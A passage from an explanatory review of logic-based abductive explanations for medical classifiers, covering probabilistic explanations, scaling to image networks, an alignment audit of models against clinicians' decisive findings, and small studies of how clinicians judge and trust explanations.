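Among all inputs that match the patient on the features in X, at least a share δ must get the same prediction as the patient, and no smaller subset of X may meet this condition. When δ = 1, X is an ordinary abductive explanation.

If we fix only raised troponin in the toy model, the other three features can combine in eight ways, and seven of these (87.5%) bring the total to 4 or more. {T} is therefore a probabilistic explanation at a threshold of 85%, though not at 90%, and it is one feature shorter than {T, E}.

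How much shorter the explanations become depends on the model. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) tested this on binarised neural networks, whose weights are restricted to −1 and 1. Their explanations were between one third and two thirds shorter than the exact ones.

Fixing an extra feature can never break an exact guarantee, but it can lower a probability. If we fix "does not smoke" as well as raised troponin, only three of the four remaining combinations lead to a prediction of disease, and the share falls from 87.5% to 75%. The deletion algorithm can therefore keep features it doesn't need. With a threshold of 85% and the order E, A, S, T, it frees E, keeps A fixed because {T, S} reaches only 75%, and then frees S. It finishes with {T, A}, although {T} alone would have been enough.

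Finding a truly minimal set of features can require checking every subset, so researchers usually settle for a "locally minimal" set, from which no single feature can be dropped. In experiments with decision trees, 99.8% of these locally minimal sets were truly minimal.

Izza, Huang and colleagues calculate the percentage by assuming that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, which is rarely true of patients. If 40% of the patients with raised troponin in an emergency department had none of the other three findings, the toy model would predict disease for 60% of those with raised troponin, not 87.5%. Both figures measure how often the model predicts disease, not the probability that a patient has it.

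### Too many explanations for one prediction

A prediction can also have far more explanations than anyone could read. For example, suppose a model predicts disease when at least 10 of 20 findings are present, and a patient has all 20. Any 10 findings are enough for the prediction, and none of the 10 can be dropped, so the prediction has 184,756 abductive explanations. In the worst case, the number of explanations grows exponentially with the number of features.

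One response is to summarise the explanations using formal feature attribution, which Izza and colleagues describe. It gives each feature a score equal to the proportion of abductive explanations that contain it. For the toy patient with two explanations, {T, E} and {T, A}, raised troponin gets 100%, pain on exertion and the abnormal ECG get 50% each, and not smoking gets 0%. In the example with 20 findings, every finding gets 50%. This is a fair summary, but the doctor can no longer see from it that any 10 findings are enough.

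Another response is to store all the explanations compactly and search them. Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, do this with a decision diagram, which they then filter, for example to remove explanations that apply only to invalid inputs. Earlier programs listed every explanation before filtering, so they could handle only small problems. The new method makes it easier for an auditor to check whether any explanation of a prediction omits a particular finding. A doctor would still have to choose which explanation to read.

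### Large networks and images

How long it takes to compute a single explanation depends heavily on the type of model. Izza and colleagues list several types for which fast methods exist, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class. For collections of trees, such as random forests, the problem is hard in theory, but solvers usually work in practice.

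Neural networks are much harder. Checking whether one set of features is sufficient is NP-complete for them, so no known method is fast in every case. The deletion algorithm needs one such check per feature, and in an image every pixel is a feature.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging neurons that behave alike. They build the smaller network so that any set of pixels sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If they can't tell from the smaller network whether a pixel is needed, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. On average, an explanation took about two minutes for a handwritten digit, 20 minutes for a small colour photograph and nearly three hours for a traffic sign. Without merging, a traffic sign took six and a half hours.

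*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) drops many pixels from the explanation at once instead of testing them one by one. It calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the output towards another class, and drops a group of pixels if their combined limits are too small to change the prediction. The limits are cautious, so the method may keep some pixels it could have dropped. The table compares *FAME* with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, on four networks.

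| Network | VERIX+: time | VERIX+: pixels | FAME: time | FAME: pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 13.9 s | 280 | 8.8 s | 225 |
| Digits, convolutional | 56.7 s | 160 | 5.6 s | 122 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 56.2 s | 313 | 5.3 s | 333 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 185.0 s | 338 | 7.4 s | 322 |

Boumazouza and colleagues ran these tests on an ordinary Apple processor. They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a common design for image networks. Their ResNet was small and classified colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, has about 50 times as many pixels.

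Both teams also give a weaker guarantee than the original definition does, because they let the remaining pixels vary only slightly from their actual values. In the FAME experiments, the limit was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Such an explanation proves that faint noise elsewhere in the image cannot change the prediction. It doesn't prove that the rest of the image is unimportant, because a larger change, such as removing a shadow from a scan, might still alter the class. In a patient's record, the equivalent guarantee might cover a slightly higher creatinine result but not one high enough to indicate kidney failure.

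The remaining difficulty, which faster computers will not solve, is that radiologists describe scans in terms of clinical findings, such as an enlarged aorta, rather than the brightness of 322 separate pixels. To avoid this, developers could have a person or a first model record the findings, then explain a second model that uses only those findings as input. The guarantee would then apply only to the second step, and any error in reading the scan would carry over into that step.

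### Where the method is usable now

Exact abductive explanations are practical today for point scores, decision trees, small networks and other classifiers that take a modest number of recorded findings. They are also realistic for a tree-based model like FAST-NSTEMI, once someone has chosen the cut-off to explain.

In *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023) apply the method to a decision tree for dengue fever with six inputs: temperature, platelet count, haematocrit (the proportion of the blood made up of red cells) and three measures of white blood cells. The tree has four possible answers, from dengue being very likely to another illness being very likely. If a patient has a haematocrit of 41.2 or less, a platelet count of 143 or less and a temperature no higher than 37.4 °C, the tree answers "dengue likely" whatever the three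 white-cell results are. A doctor could learn this before ordering those tests, although they might still be worth ordering for other reasons. Béjar and colleagues also prove that neither missing values nor rules that exclude impossible patients increase the computational complexity of finding an explanation.

The method isn't ready for the large networks that analyze medical scans. It can give guarantees about faint noise in small images, and its explanations are sets of pixels. It is even further from working on large language models, because their input can be almost any text and because, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge, the tools that check sufficiency cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

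## Testing whether a model relies on the findings clinicians treat as decisive

A classifier can diagnose every patient in a test correctly without needing the findings that a doctor considers decisive. A solver can detect this if the classifier is small enough for exact explanations. Sonna and Grastien proposed an audit that does this in a paper for Australasian Computer Science Week 2026, and tried it on data about breast tumours, heart disease and mental health.

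A correct prediction is called misaligned if the model can reach it without the decisive findings. The prediction itself does no harm, since the diagnosis is right, but the model may be using a pattern that will fail for other patients.

### Critical properties and two tests of alignment

A critical property is a finding, or a combination of findings, that clinicians treat as enough for a positive diagnosis. For example, a scan that shows the tear would be enough to diagnose aortic dissection, whatever the patient's age or blood results. A critical case is a patient who has the critical property, and a critical explanation is an abductive explanation that includes that property.

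The audit covers only critical cases, because for other patients the clinicians' rule gives no answer to compare with the model's.

Sonna and Grastien give two definitions of alignment. Under the strict one, the model must predict disease and every abductive explanation of the prediction must contain the critical property. Under the relaxed one, which they propose after seeing their results, only one of the explanations has to contain it.

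The toy patient has raised troponin (T), pain on exertion (E) and an abnormal ECG (A), and the prediction has two explanations, {T, E} and {T, A}. If clinicians regard raised troponin as decisive, the prediction passes the strict test, because both explanations contain T. If they regard raised troponin together with pain on exertion as decisive, the prediction fails the strict test but passes the relaxed one, because only {T, E} contains both findings.

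The strict test is easier to compute than the relaxed one. A correct prediction passes the strict test exactly when each critical finding is necessary, which takes one solver check per finding. For the relaxed test, Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given feature appears in some explanation is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which a higher feature value never lowers the predicted class.

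### How the audit works

For each critical case, the audit first runs the model. If the model predicts no disease, it has misclassified the case. If it predicts disease, the audit keeps the rest of the record fixed and uses a solver to search for values of the critical findings that would change the prediction.

The solver holds the other findings fixed and searches for values of the decisive findings that would change the prediction. If it finds none, the other findings guarantee the prediction by themselves and the case is misaligned. The deletion algorithm then trims those other findings to a minimal explanation, which is the evidence of misalignment. If the solver does find such values, the audit counts the case as aligned.

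For example, suppose the toy patient also smokes and clinicians regard raised troponin as decisive. The other three findings guarantee the prediction without it, so the case is misaligned, and the evidence is {E, A, S}. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a type of sentence that would let a doctor assess this: "The model would predict disease even if troponin were normal, because the patient has pain on exertion, has an abnormal ECG and smokes."

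The published pseudocode for this procedure appears to contain an error. It has two tests, one after freeing the critical findings and one inside the trimming loop. Both look for an input with the same prediction, d, as the patient:

there is an input x′ that agrees with the patient on the fixed findings, and k(x′) = d

The patient's own record always meets this condition. Taken literally, the algorithm would therefore restore every finding it tried to drop and report every correctly classified critical case as misaligned. The definition of an abductive explanation requires a search for a different prediction:

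there is an input x′ that agrees with the patient on the fixed findings, and k(x′) ≠ d

If such an input exists once the critical findings are free, the case is aligned and the procedure should stop. If one exists inside the loop, the procedure should restore the finding it just freed. Changing the sign alone would not repair the pseudocode, because the first test's stop and continue branches would then be reversed. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives the basic deletion algorithm with the correct sign. Their 2026 results also include many aligned cases, which the pseudocode as printed could never produce, so a misprint is more likely than a faulty experiment.

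Even with that correction, the algorithm would still differ from the strict definition, which requires every explanation to contain all the critical findings. The algorithm frees all of these findings at once, so it detects only explanations that contain none of them. The corrected algorithm matches a test for discrimination in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, which proves that a decision depends on protected features, such as gender, exactly when each of its explanations contains at least one of them. That test suits discrimination, where relying on even one protected feature is unacceptable, but it is too lenient when findings are decisive only in combination.

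The table applies each test to the toy patient with a total of 6, for four possible critical properties. The last column shows whether the critical findings would be enough to guarantee the model's prediction if everything else could vary.

| Critical property | Strict: every explanation contains all of it | Relaxed: at least one contains all of it | Corrected algorithm: no explanation avoids it entirely | Enough by itself for the model |
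|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {T, E} | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {E} | no | yes | no | no |
| {T, E, A} | no | no | yes | yes |

In the first row, the prediction passes all three alignment tests even though the model disagrees with the clinicians. They consider raised troponin enough for a diagnosis, but a patient with only that finding scores 3, and the model predicts no disease. The audit would count such a patient as misclassified, but only if the data included one. A solver could find the problem without one by fixing the critical findings, letting everything else vary and searching for a prediction of no disease. This check follows more directly from the definition of a critical property, since clinicians treat such a property as sufficient for a diagnosis, not necessary.

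The last row shows the opposite disagreement. Clinicians require all three findings, but two are enough to determine the model's prediction, so no minimal explanation can contain all three.

### What the audit found

Sonna and Grastien used three public datasets and converted every feature to a yes-or-no value. The first contains computer measurements of cell nuclei in needle samples from 569 breast tumours. The second covers 303 heart patients, with 13 features each. The third contains 1,242 survey responses from technology workers, and its outcome is whether the person had sought mental health treatment.

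The researchers trained three models on each dataset. One was a single-layer neural network, and another was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They call the third SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, a method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps.

Sonna and Grastien took the critical properties from the training data, not from clinicians. They searched for combinations of values that occurred only in positive cases and treated these as the clinicians' rules.

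| Data | Critical property found in the data | Critical cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Concave points below 0.033 and texture below 18.84 | 180 | At best about 14% aligned |
| Heart disease | Woman with typical angina and no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy, a type of live X-ray | 37 | Between under 6% and about 14% misaligned |
| Mental health | A combination of five survey answers | 16 | Not tested, because it covered so few people |

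None of the models misclassified a critical case. The SGD model was the best aligned on both medical datasets, and the neural network was the worst. But the differences on the heart data are small. With 37 critical cases, the reported percentages correspond to about two misaligned cases for the SGD model and five for the neural network.

If the experiments followed the algorithm with its sign corrected, the percentages may also overstate how well the models align. Some cases counted as aligned could have an explanation that contains only part of the critical property, which would fail the strict definition. The share of strictly aligned tumours would then be at most 14%, and the true misalignment on the heart data could be higher than reported.

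Sonna and Grastien also counted how many positive cases each feature value affected. On the breast data, the value that affected the most cases was a small "worst" radius (the average of the three largest radii in the sample) for the neural network and the SGD model, and low concavity for logistic regression. Neither feature belongs to the critical property. On the heart data, having no coloured vessels affected the most cases for both logistic regression (41 of 165) and SGD (47), and this feature does belong to the critical property. Sonna and Grastien give no such counts for the neural network on the heart data.

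They suggest that a mismatch between a model's leading features and the critical property can serve as an early warning of misalignment. This is plausible, but two datasets are very little evidence for it. They also suggest that the heart models did better because clinical knowledge determined the cut-offs for the heart features, whereas the cut-offs for the tumour features were medians. They did not test this separately, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

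In the mental health data, being a US citizen affected 158 of the 553 positive cases for logistic regression and 165 for the SGD model. Sonna and Grastien describe it as the leading feature for both, although in their table another feature has a slightly higher count for the SGD model, at 173. For the neural network, having medical coverage affected the most cases, at 186.

These features are plausible predictors because the outcome is seeking treatment, which insurance and country can affect. They would be poor grounds for deciding whether someone is ill. A theorem in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* shows that if a protected feature appears in even one explanation of one decision, the classifier must treat some pair of possible people who differ only in protected features differently. So if citizenship is the only protected feature, two employees who answer everything else identically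 could get different predictions because one is not a US citizen.

### Reading the rules as a doctor would

A pathologist would find the breast-cancer rule odd. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) defines "concave points" as the number of indentations in the outline of a cell nucleus, and "texture" as the variation in its grey levels. Under the rule, few indentations and an even texture are enough to diagnose cancer. But irregular outlines are a well-known sign of malignancy, so a smooth outline should count against cancer. The small radius and low concavity that most affected the models should also count against it.

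One possible explanation is that the diagnosis labels were read the wrong way round. Sonna and Grastien report 357 positive diagnoses in this dataset, but a copy of the original data description at Florida State University lists 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. The documentation for *load_breast_cancer*, the function that loads the data in the scikit-learn programming library, shows that malignant tumours are coded as 0 and benign ones as 1. Anyone who assumed that 1 meant disease would count the 357 benign tumours as cancers.

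The heart data also support this. Sonna and Grastien report 165 positive cases. The original data description, in Hugging Face's *heart disease.names*, gives 164 patients without heart disease and 139 with it, so 165 matches neither group exactly. It does match a 303-row copy on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, in which 165 patients have the value 1. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) found that the outcome in this copy is reversed, so those 165 are the patients without heart disease.

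The heart rule is also odd as a sign of disease. The outcome in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) depends on whether any major vessel has lost more than half its diameter. Patients with such narrowing have about 1.1 coloured vessels on average, compared with 0.3 for the others, so having none points away from disease.

The rule's "typical angina" label may also be wrong. *Typical Angina, Reversed* concludes that the original documentation attached this label to the wrong group of patients, and that most copies repeat the mistake. Depending on which code Sonna and Grastien used, their rule could describe women with the classic chest pain of heart disease or women without it.

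The reversal is an inference from the counts and the direction of the rules. It is fairly strong, because a correct count of malignant tumours would have been 212 and two datasets show the same pattern. The 357 are also unlikely to be the models' own predictions, since three different models would probably not have produced exactly the same number.

PulseAugur, a news aggregator with machine-written summaries, reports that Sonna has since withdrawn the preprint. The report gives no reason, so the withdrawal isn't evidence about the labels.

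If the labels are reversed, the breast rule means that no malignant tumour in the data had both few indentations and an even texture, which might help to rule cancer out. If the models misclassified no critical cases, that would then mean they raised no false alarms about 180 benign tumours, but it would not show how many cancers they missed. The comparison with clinicians would also fail, because no clinician treats few indentations and an even texture as proof of cancer.

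The definitions and the corrected algorithm would be unaffected, because they work the same way whichever class an auditor calls positive. The percentages could also stand as measurements of how often a model can predict one of its two classes without a particular combination of values. An auditor could rerun the whole procedure with the correct labels and with rules from cardiologists and pathologists.

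Rules from specialists would be better even if the labels were correct. A combination with no exceptions in a dataset may still have exceptions elsewhere. If a fraction r of all patients with the combination are exceptions, the chance of seeing none among 37 such patients is (1 − r)³⁷, which is 5% when r is about 8%. So the heart data cannot rule out an exception rate of several per cent. For the 180 tumours, the limit is about 1.7%. Both calculations assume that someone chose the rule before looking at the data. Searching through many combinations makes it more likely that one will have no exceptions by chance.

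A mined rule can also contain features that no doctor would regard as decisive. The heart rule includes being a woman because that condition helped to remove the exceptions. A model that made the same predictions without considering the patient's sex would be misaligned under the strict definition, even though it would arguably be a better model.

### When another explanation is the same reason

Some of the misalignment on the breast data may come from near-duplicate features. Of the seven key predictive features that Sonna and Grastien list, four measure the size of the nuclei (two radii, a perimeter and an area) and three measure indentations. "Concave points" counts the indentations, and "concavity" measures how severe they are. If a model used concavity instead of concave points, its explanation would lack the critical property, but a pathologist would hardly consider it a different reason.

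Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring the connections between features can produce a huge number of redundant explanations. Under the strict test, the model can fail on any one of them. Cooper and Amgoud remove redundant explanations by comparing their coverage, the set of cases to which each applies. Suppose severe indentations occur only in nuclei with many indentations, and either feature alone is enough to determine the model's prediction. The explanation "severe indentations" then applies only to cases that "many indentations" already covers, so an auditor can discard it.

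An explanation can also omit a finding and still depend on it. The earlier paper by Sonna and Grastien describes Yahya, a man whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The explanation doesn't mention gender, but it includes being single and borrowing to buy a car. The data contain no single women who borrowed for that purpose, so the explanation applies only to men. If an ECG pattern occurred only in patients with raised troponin, an explanation could similarly include the pattern and omit troponin, yet apply only to those patients. The alignment audit would report that case as misaligned.

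Two models can provably give the same decision for every real person even though only one of them counts as biased. A similar problem affects alignment. If findings P and Q always occur together, a model that uses only P and a model that uses only Q will agree about every patient. If P is the critical property, only the first model will pass. The difference could matter at another hospital, where one finding might occur without the other because the equipment or patients are different. Adding the rule "P and Q go together" to the audit would let the second model pass, but it would also hide that model's dependence on the rule.

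### Whether extra reasons are a fault

Even without the duplicates, a prediction may have several distinct explanations, and Sonna and Grastien acknowledge that the strict test can then be unfair. They argue that clinicians rely on critical properties to diagnose quickly and accurately, whereas a model can consider many features at once and may find other relevant factors. They therefore introduced the relaxed test, but leave its validation to future work.

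A model can fail the strict test while following the clinicians' rules perfectly, which makes the case against the test stronger than their argument suggests. Suppose clinicians regard either of two findings, P or Q, as enough for a diagnosis, and the model predicts disease exactly when at least one is present. For a patient with both, the explanations are {P} and {Q}. Neither finding appears in both explanations, so the prediction is misaligned with respect to each.

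The relaxed test has the opposite weakness. Suppose another model predicts disease if a photograph shows either P or a bandage. For a patient with both, {P} is one of the explanations, so the prediction passes, even though the model would predict disease in anyone with a bandage.

Both models pass the relaxed test and fail the strict one. They differ in whether the second explanation is medically sound, which a solver cannot determine. The strict test is therefore more useful for finding explanations that need a doctor's attention than for grading models. Each explanation it finds is a rule about every patient who fits it, and a specialist can consider whether to accept that rule for a patient who lacks the decisive finding. A cardiologist might accept pain on exertion, an abnormal ECG and smoking as grounds for investigating coronary disease, but reject them as grounds for diagnosing a heart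 attack when troponin is normal.

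## What makes an explanation clinically relevant

A correct explanation can be irrelevant to clinical work. For example, a cardiologist can judge a rule about pain on exertion and smoking but not a list of 322 pixels, even if both explain a prediction correctly.

It is hard to say in general what else an explanation needs. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, asked 39 clinicians, developers and researchers in two rounds of questionnaires. Many struggled to rate the proposed definitions because they thought the answer depended on who needs the explanation and why. Similarly, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration write in *Evaluating Explainability* that an explanation should relate to the specific clinical task and the user's field of expertise.

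The literature suggests that a clinically relevant explanation should be faithful to the model, use clinical terms, allow comparison with the clinician's own judgement, concern the particular patient, help with the next decision, and be quick enough to read. These conditions can conflict, and an explanation can appear to meet one of them when it doesn't.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to a clinician. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), faithful explanations let doctors learn when a model works and when it doesn't, and an implausible explanation can alert them to an error in a particular case.

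*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) splits faithfulness into soundness (the explanation is true of the model) and completeness (it contains enough information to work out the output). Abductive explanations meet both requirements for the patient they describe. But they can fail the survey's clarity requirement, which calls for a single rationale, because one prediction may have several abductive explanations.

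An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be implausible. If a model relies on bandages in photographs of skin, "there is a bandage" is a faithful explanation, although a dermatologist would rightly find it absurd. Replacing it with a more plausible explanation would hide the model's reliance on bandages.

A plausible explanation may also be unfaithful. If the screen gave raised troponin as the reason for the prediction for the toy patient with all four findings, a cardiologist would probably approve. But for this patient, raised troponin is neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) similarly notes that an explanation can make sense to a person without representing the model's internal reasoning.

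Plausibility is easy to measure and to mistake for faithfulness. Lago and colleagues distinguish the two in an experiment with 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. They compared two methods of drawing saliency maps for a lesion detector, and one of them, Ablation CAM, highlighted the true lesion much more reliably than the other. This comparison measures plausibility, because if the detector had reacted to something else in the breast, a faithful map would have highlighted that instead and scored badly. The maps also changed noticeably with the radiation dose, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable, so a radiologist might see different explanations for nearly identical images.

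Some tests of faithfulness are too easy to pass. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) checked whether each explanation implied the same output as the model, and the SHAP explanations did in all 50 cases. But SHAP scores add up to the model's output by construction, so they could hardly have failed this check. Passing it does not show whether SHAP put the features in the right order.

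### Explaining a diagnosis in clinical terms

Lim and colleagues' heart-sound system takes its terms from the murmur diagrams that medical students learn, which show how loud a murmur is at each point in the heartbeat. A normal beat makes two sounds, "lub" and "dub". The heart pumps blood out between them (systole) and refills after the "dub" (diastole). Each valve disease has an expected murmur.

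| Diagnosis | Fault | Phase | Expected shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | The aortic valve is stiff and narrow | Systole | A rise, then a fall |
| Mitral regurgitation | The mitral valve leaks | Systole | Level |
| Mitral valve prolapse | The mitral valve pops open | Systole | A click, then level |
| Mitral stenosis | The mitral valve is too narrow | Diastole | A click, a fall, a level rumble, then a rise |

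The system, DiagramNet, tests which of these shapes fits the recording:

1. It calculates the loudness at each moment of a one-second recording.
2. A neural network marks where the murmur starts and ends.
3. The same network makes a first guess at the diagnosis.
4. For each possible diagnosis, the program lays the expected shape, built from straight lines, over the murmur.
5. It adjusts the slopes and turning points of each shape until the fit is as close as possible.
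6. It compares how badly each shape still fits and combines this with the heart phase to make a second prediction.
7. A final layer combines the two predictions into one diagnosis.

The misfit in step 6 is the average squared gap between the shape and the recording:

misfit = average over the murmur of (shape(t) − loudness(t))²

Lim and colleagues used 1,000 recordings, 200 for each of the four diseases and 200 of normal hearts, and cut them into overlapping one-second pieces. DiagramNet diagnosed 96.8% of the test pieces correctly, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary neural network, so explaining in clinical terms did not reduce accuracy here. Some of the gain may come from DiagramNet's extra training labels, which marked where each murmur was.

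A list of sufficient features would be of little use for the same task, because one second of sound is 8,000 numbers and a doctor would learn nothing from seeing the 2,000 that guaranteed the diagnosis. The diagram shows a pattern that the doctor can listen for and that follows from a physical fault in a valve. It can also show how poorly the other diagnoses fit, which is close to how a doctor works through a differential diagnosis. But the diagram does not guarantee the diagnosis, because the final layer also uses the network's first guess. A shape may therefore fit well without having decided the answer.

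The explanation can even reverse the model's actual reasoning. The mitral stenosis shape has so many adjustable parts that it also fits murmurs from valve prolapse. Lim and colleagues explain that the system rejects mitral stenosis in such a case because the murmur occurs in systole, and a cardiologist would accept that. But by their own description, the model doesn't detect the phase separately. It records "diastole" if its first guess was mitral stenosis and "systole" otherwise, so the murmur counts as systolic because the model has already guessed a different diagnosis.

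Their tests would not have caught this because they compared the predicted shapes with murmurs that people had marked by hand. They call this measure faithfulness, but in Lago and colleagues' terms it is plausibility.

A familiar name in an explanation can hide a difference between what a model computes and what a clinician expects. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that suggests which of four conditions to treat. Its explanations use scores named after standard questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9 for depression, which helped the psychologists follow them. But the model learns its own weight for each answer and may ignore some answers, so its PHQ-9 score isn't the total a psychologist would calculate.

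### Comparing a prediction with one's own judgement

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), a case study from Norway, suggests that clinicians may care less about how a model works than about whether they can check its output against their own view. The model in the study estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only between the ages of one and two, but treatment helps more if it starts before six months. The researchers followed the developers for 18 months as they tried the model with three clinicians and nine infants.

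Asking the clinicians what explanations they wanted had taught the developers little, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, the clinicians agreed, and no one asked anything. For the second, it also predicted 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them, whom the study calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

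The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician replayed ten seconds of a video, pointing at the screen, until the other two saw the sign too. This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so clinicians could replay the stretches with the highest risk.

The third infant had an overall risk of 8%, with a rise near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. The developers had expected to need SHAP or a similar method and were surprised that the graph was enough.

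The eighth infant was a harder test because the model gave a risk of 76%, whereas the clinicians had judged it to be low. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

The graph faithfully shows the model's own output for each stretch, but it shows only where the predicted risk was high, not why. The clenched fist was the clinicians' explanation, and nothing in the graph indicates that the model used it. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians come to believe that the system reasons as they do and check it too lightly. When it disagrees with them, they may assume that they have missed something. Hanne's reaction to the eighth infant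 could be an example of this or a sensible second look, and the study doesn't report whether the child developed cerebral palsy. The study is also small, and two of its authors were among the interviewees.

The rules of the trial allowed the team to show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the clinicians always had their own judgement to compare it with. A doctor who sees "heart attack, 90%" before examining the patient has not yet formed one.

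Clinicians may also have information that the model lacks. The Danish psychologists rely heavily on what applicants write in their own words, which can reveal a risk of suicide, but the model received only questionnaire answers and background details. One medical student who tried DiagramNet wanted to know where on the chest the murmur was loudest. For the man with the torn aorta, the missing information was the murmur itself. An explanation built only from the model's inputs won't show what is missing, so the display needs to list these gaps separately.

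### Specific, useful and quick to read

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) tested explanations on 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one other specialist. Their prototype uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of changes in blood values that would lower the risk, and a rule from Anchors, which looks for a set of features that is nearly always enough for the prediction.

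The rule listed two blood values and gave a risk between 67% and 100%. Ten of the 15 participants found it too simple to be very useful. One "already" knew it and didn't need an AI to repeat it. Another couldn't tell from it which patients to see first.

These complaints matter for abductive explanations, which work in much the same way. Dropping every unnecessary fact leaves a rule that applies to many patients, so it contains little about this one. An auditor checking for alignment would welcome a reason that every cardiologist knows, but a cardiologist at the bedside would learn nothing from it. Still, two participants ranked the rule first, and some thought it would suit a discharge letter or a doctor working outside their own field.

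A short reason can be valuable when it points to something the clinician has overlooked. One invented patient in the Danish study feared bridges and heights but had low total scores on every questionnaire. The psychologists usually relied on those totals and found the case difficult. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because the patient had answered "yes" when asked if they had one. Several psychologists had missed that answer and accepted the reason as soon as they saw it.

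An explanation can be specific to the patient and still be a poor guide to treatment. In the study by Haas and colleagues, each row in the table of changed blood values described the model correctly, as a contrastive explanation does, but was not treatment advice. The table suggested that a higher haemoglobin level would lower the predicted risk, and one cardiologist feared that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong step. Another participant objected that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The table also included a sodium level that one cardiologist considered incompatible with life.

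The sooner a clinician must act, the quicker an explanation has to be. Bergomi and colleagues timed two doctors as they thought aloud about whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on a small decision tree. Half a minute is a long time for a doctor with a crowded waiting room. The Norwegian clinicians were willing to replay a three-minute video, which takes much longer, because their next step was a follow-up appointment rather than an emergency drug.

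Better design can save some of this time. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer to use a detailed diagram than an ordinary saliency map. Adding interactive arrows to the diagram cut response times by 30% and improved accuracy.

### What clinicians like and what helps them

The interview and preference studies are small, and they don't all favour the same kind of explanation.

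| Study | Participants | Decision | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | 7 medical students | Which valve disease a murmur indicates | Six found the murmur diagram more convincing than saliency maps |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 hospital doctors | Hospital or home for COVID-19 | Infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP in 72% of evaluations, emergency doctors in 44% |
| Haas and colleagues | 15 cardiovascular staff | Whether heart failure is about to worsen | 12 ranked SHAP first and 10 ranked Anchors last |
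| Kelly and colleagues | 5 psychologists | Which condition to treat online | They valued reasons for and against, familiar scores and a display of uncertainty |

SHAP did well because people could understand its bar chart at a glance, but none of these clinicians could check whether its scores were right. Preferences also depend on the clinician's job. Emergency doctors chose the decision tree in 36% of evaluations, and one said it resembled the flowcharts they already use mentally.

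Trust is a poor measure of benefit too. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. But higher trust helps patients only when the model is right. In the murmur study by Lim and colleagues, students trusted the system in 12 of 14 cases after seeing a murmur diagram and in 13 of 26 after seeing a saliency map. They saw only correct diagnoses, so the study does not show whether a neat diagram of the wrong murmur would also have persuaded them.

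In the COVID-19 study, each doctor saw five correct predictions and five incorrect ones, and on average they agreed with 86% of all ten. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they would still have accepted 72% of the incorrect ones. Two doctors who had described themselves as sceptical about AI agreed with 90% of all the predictions they saw.

The study shows that doctors can find explanations clear and helpful while accepting many wrong predictions. It doesn't prove that the explanations misled them, because no group of doctors judged the same cases without explanations, and the incorrect cases seem to have been harder. The study also counted a prediction as incorrect when it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the hospital's choice may not always have been better. Testing whether explanations improve decisions would require controlled experiments.

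One of the Danish psychologists trusted the model more after several cases because its predictions kept matching the psychologist's own judgments, but saw the problem with this, adding, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well."

### Reasons that are new to medicine

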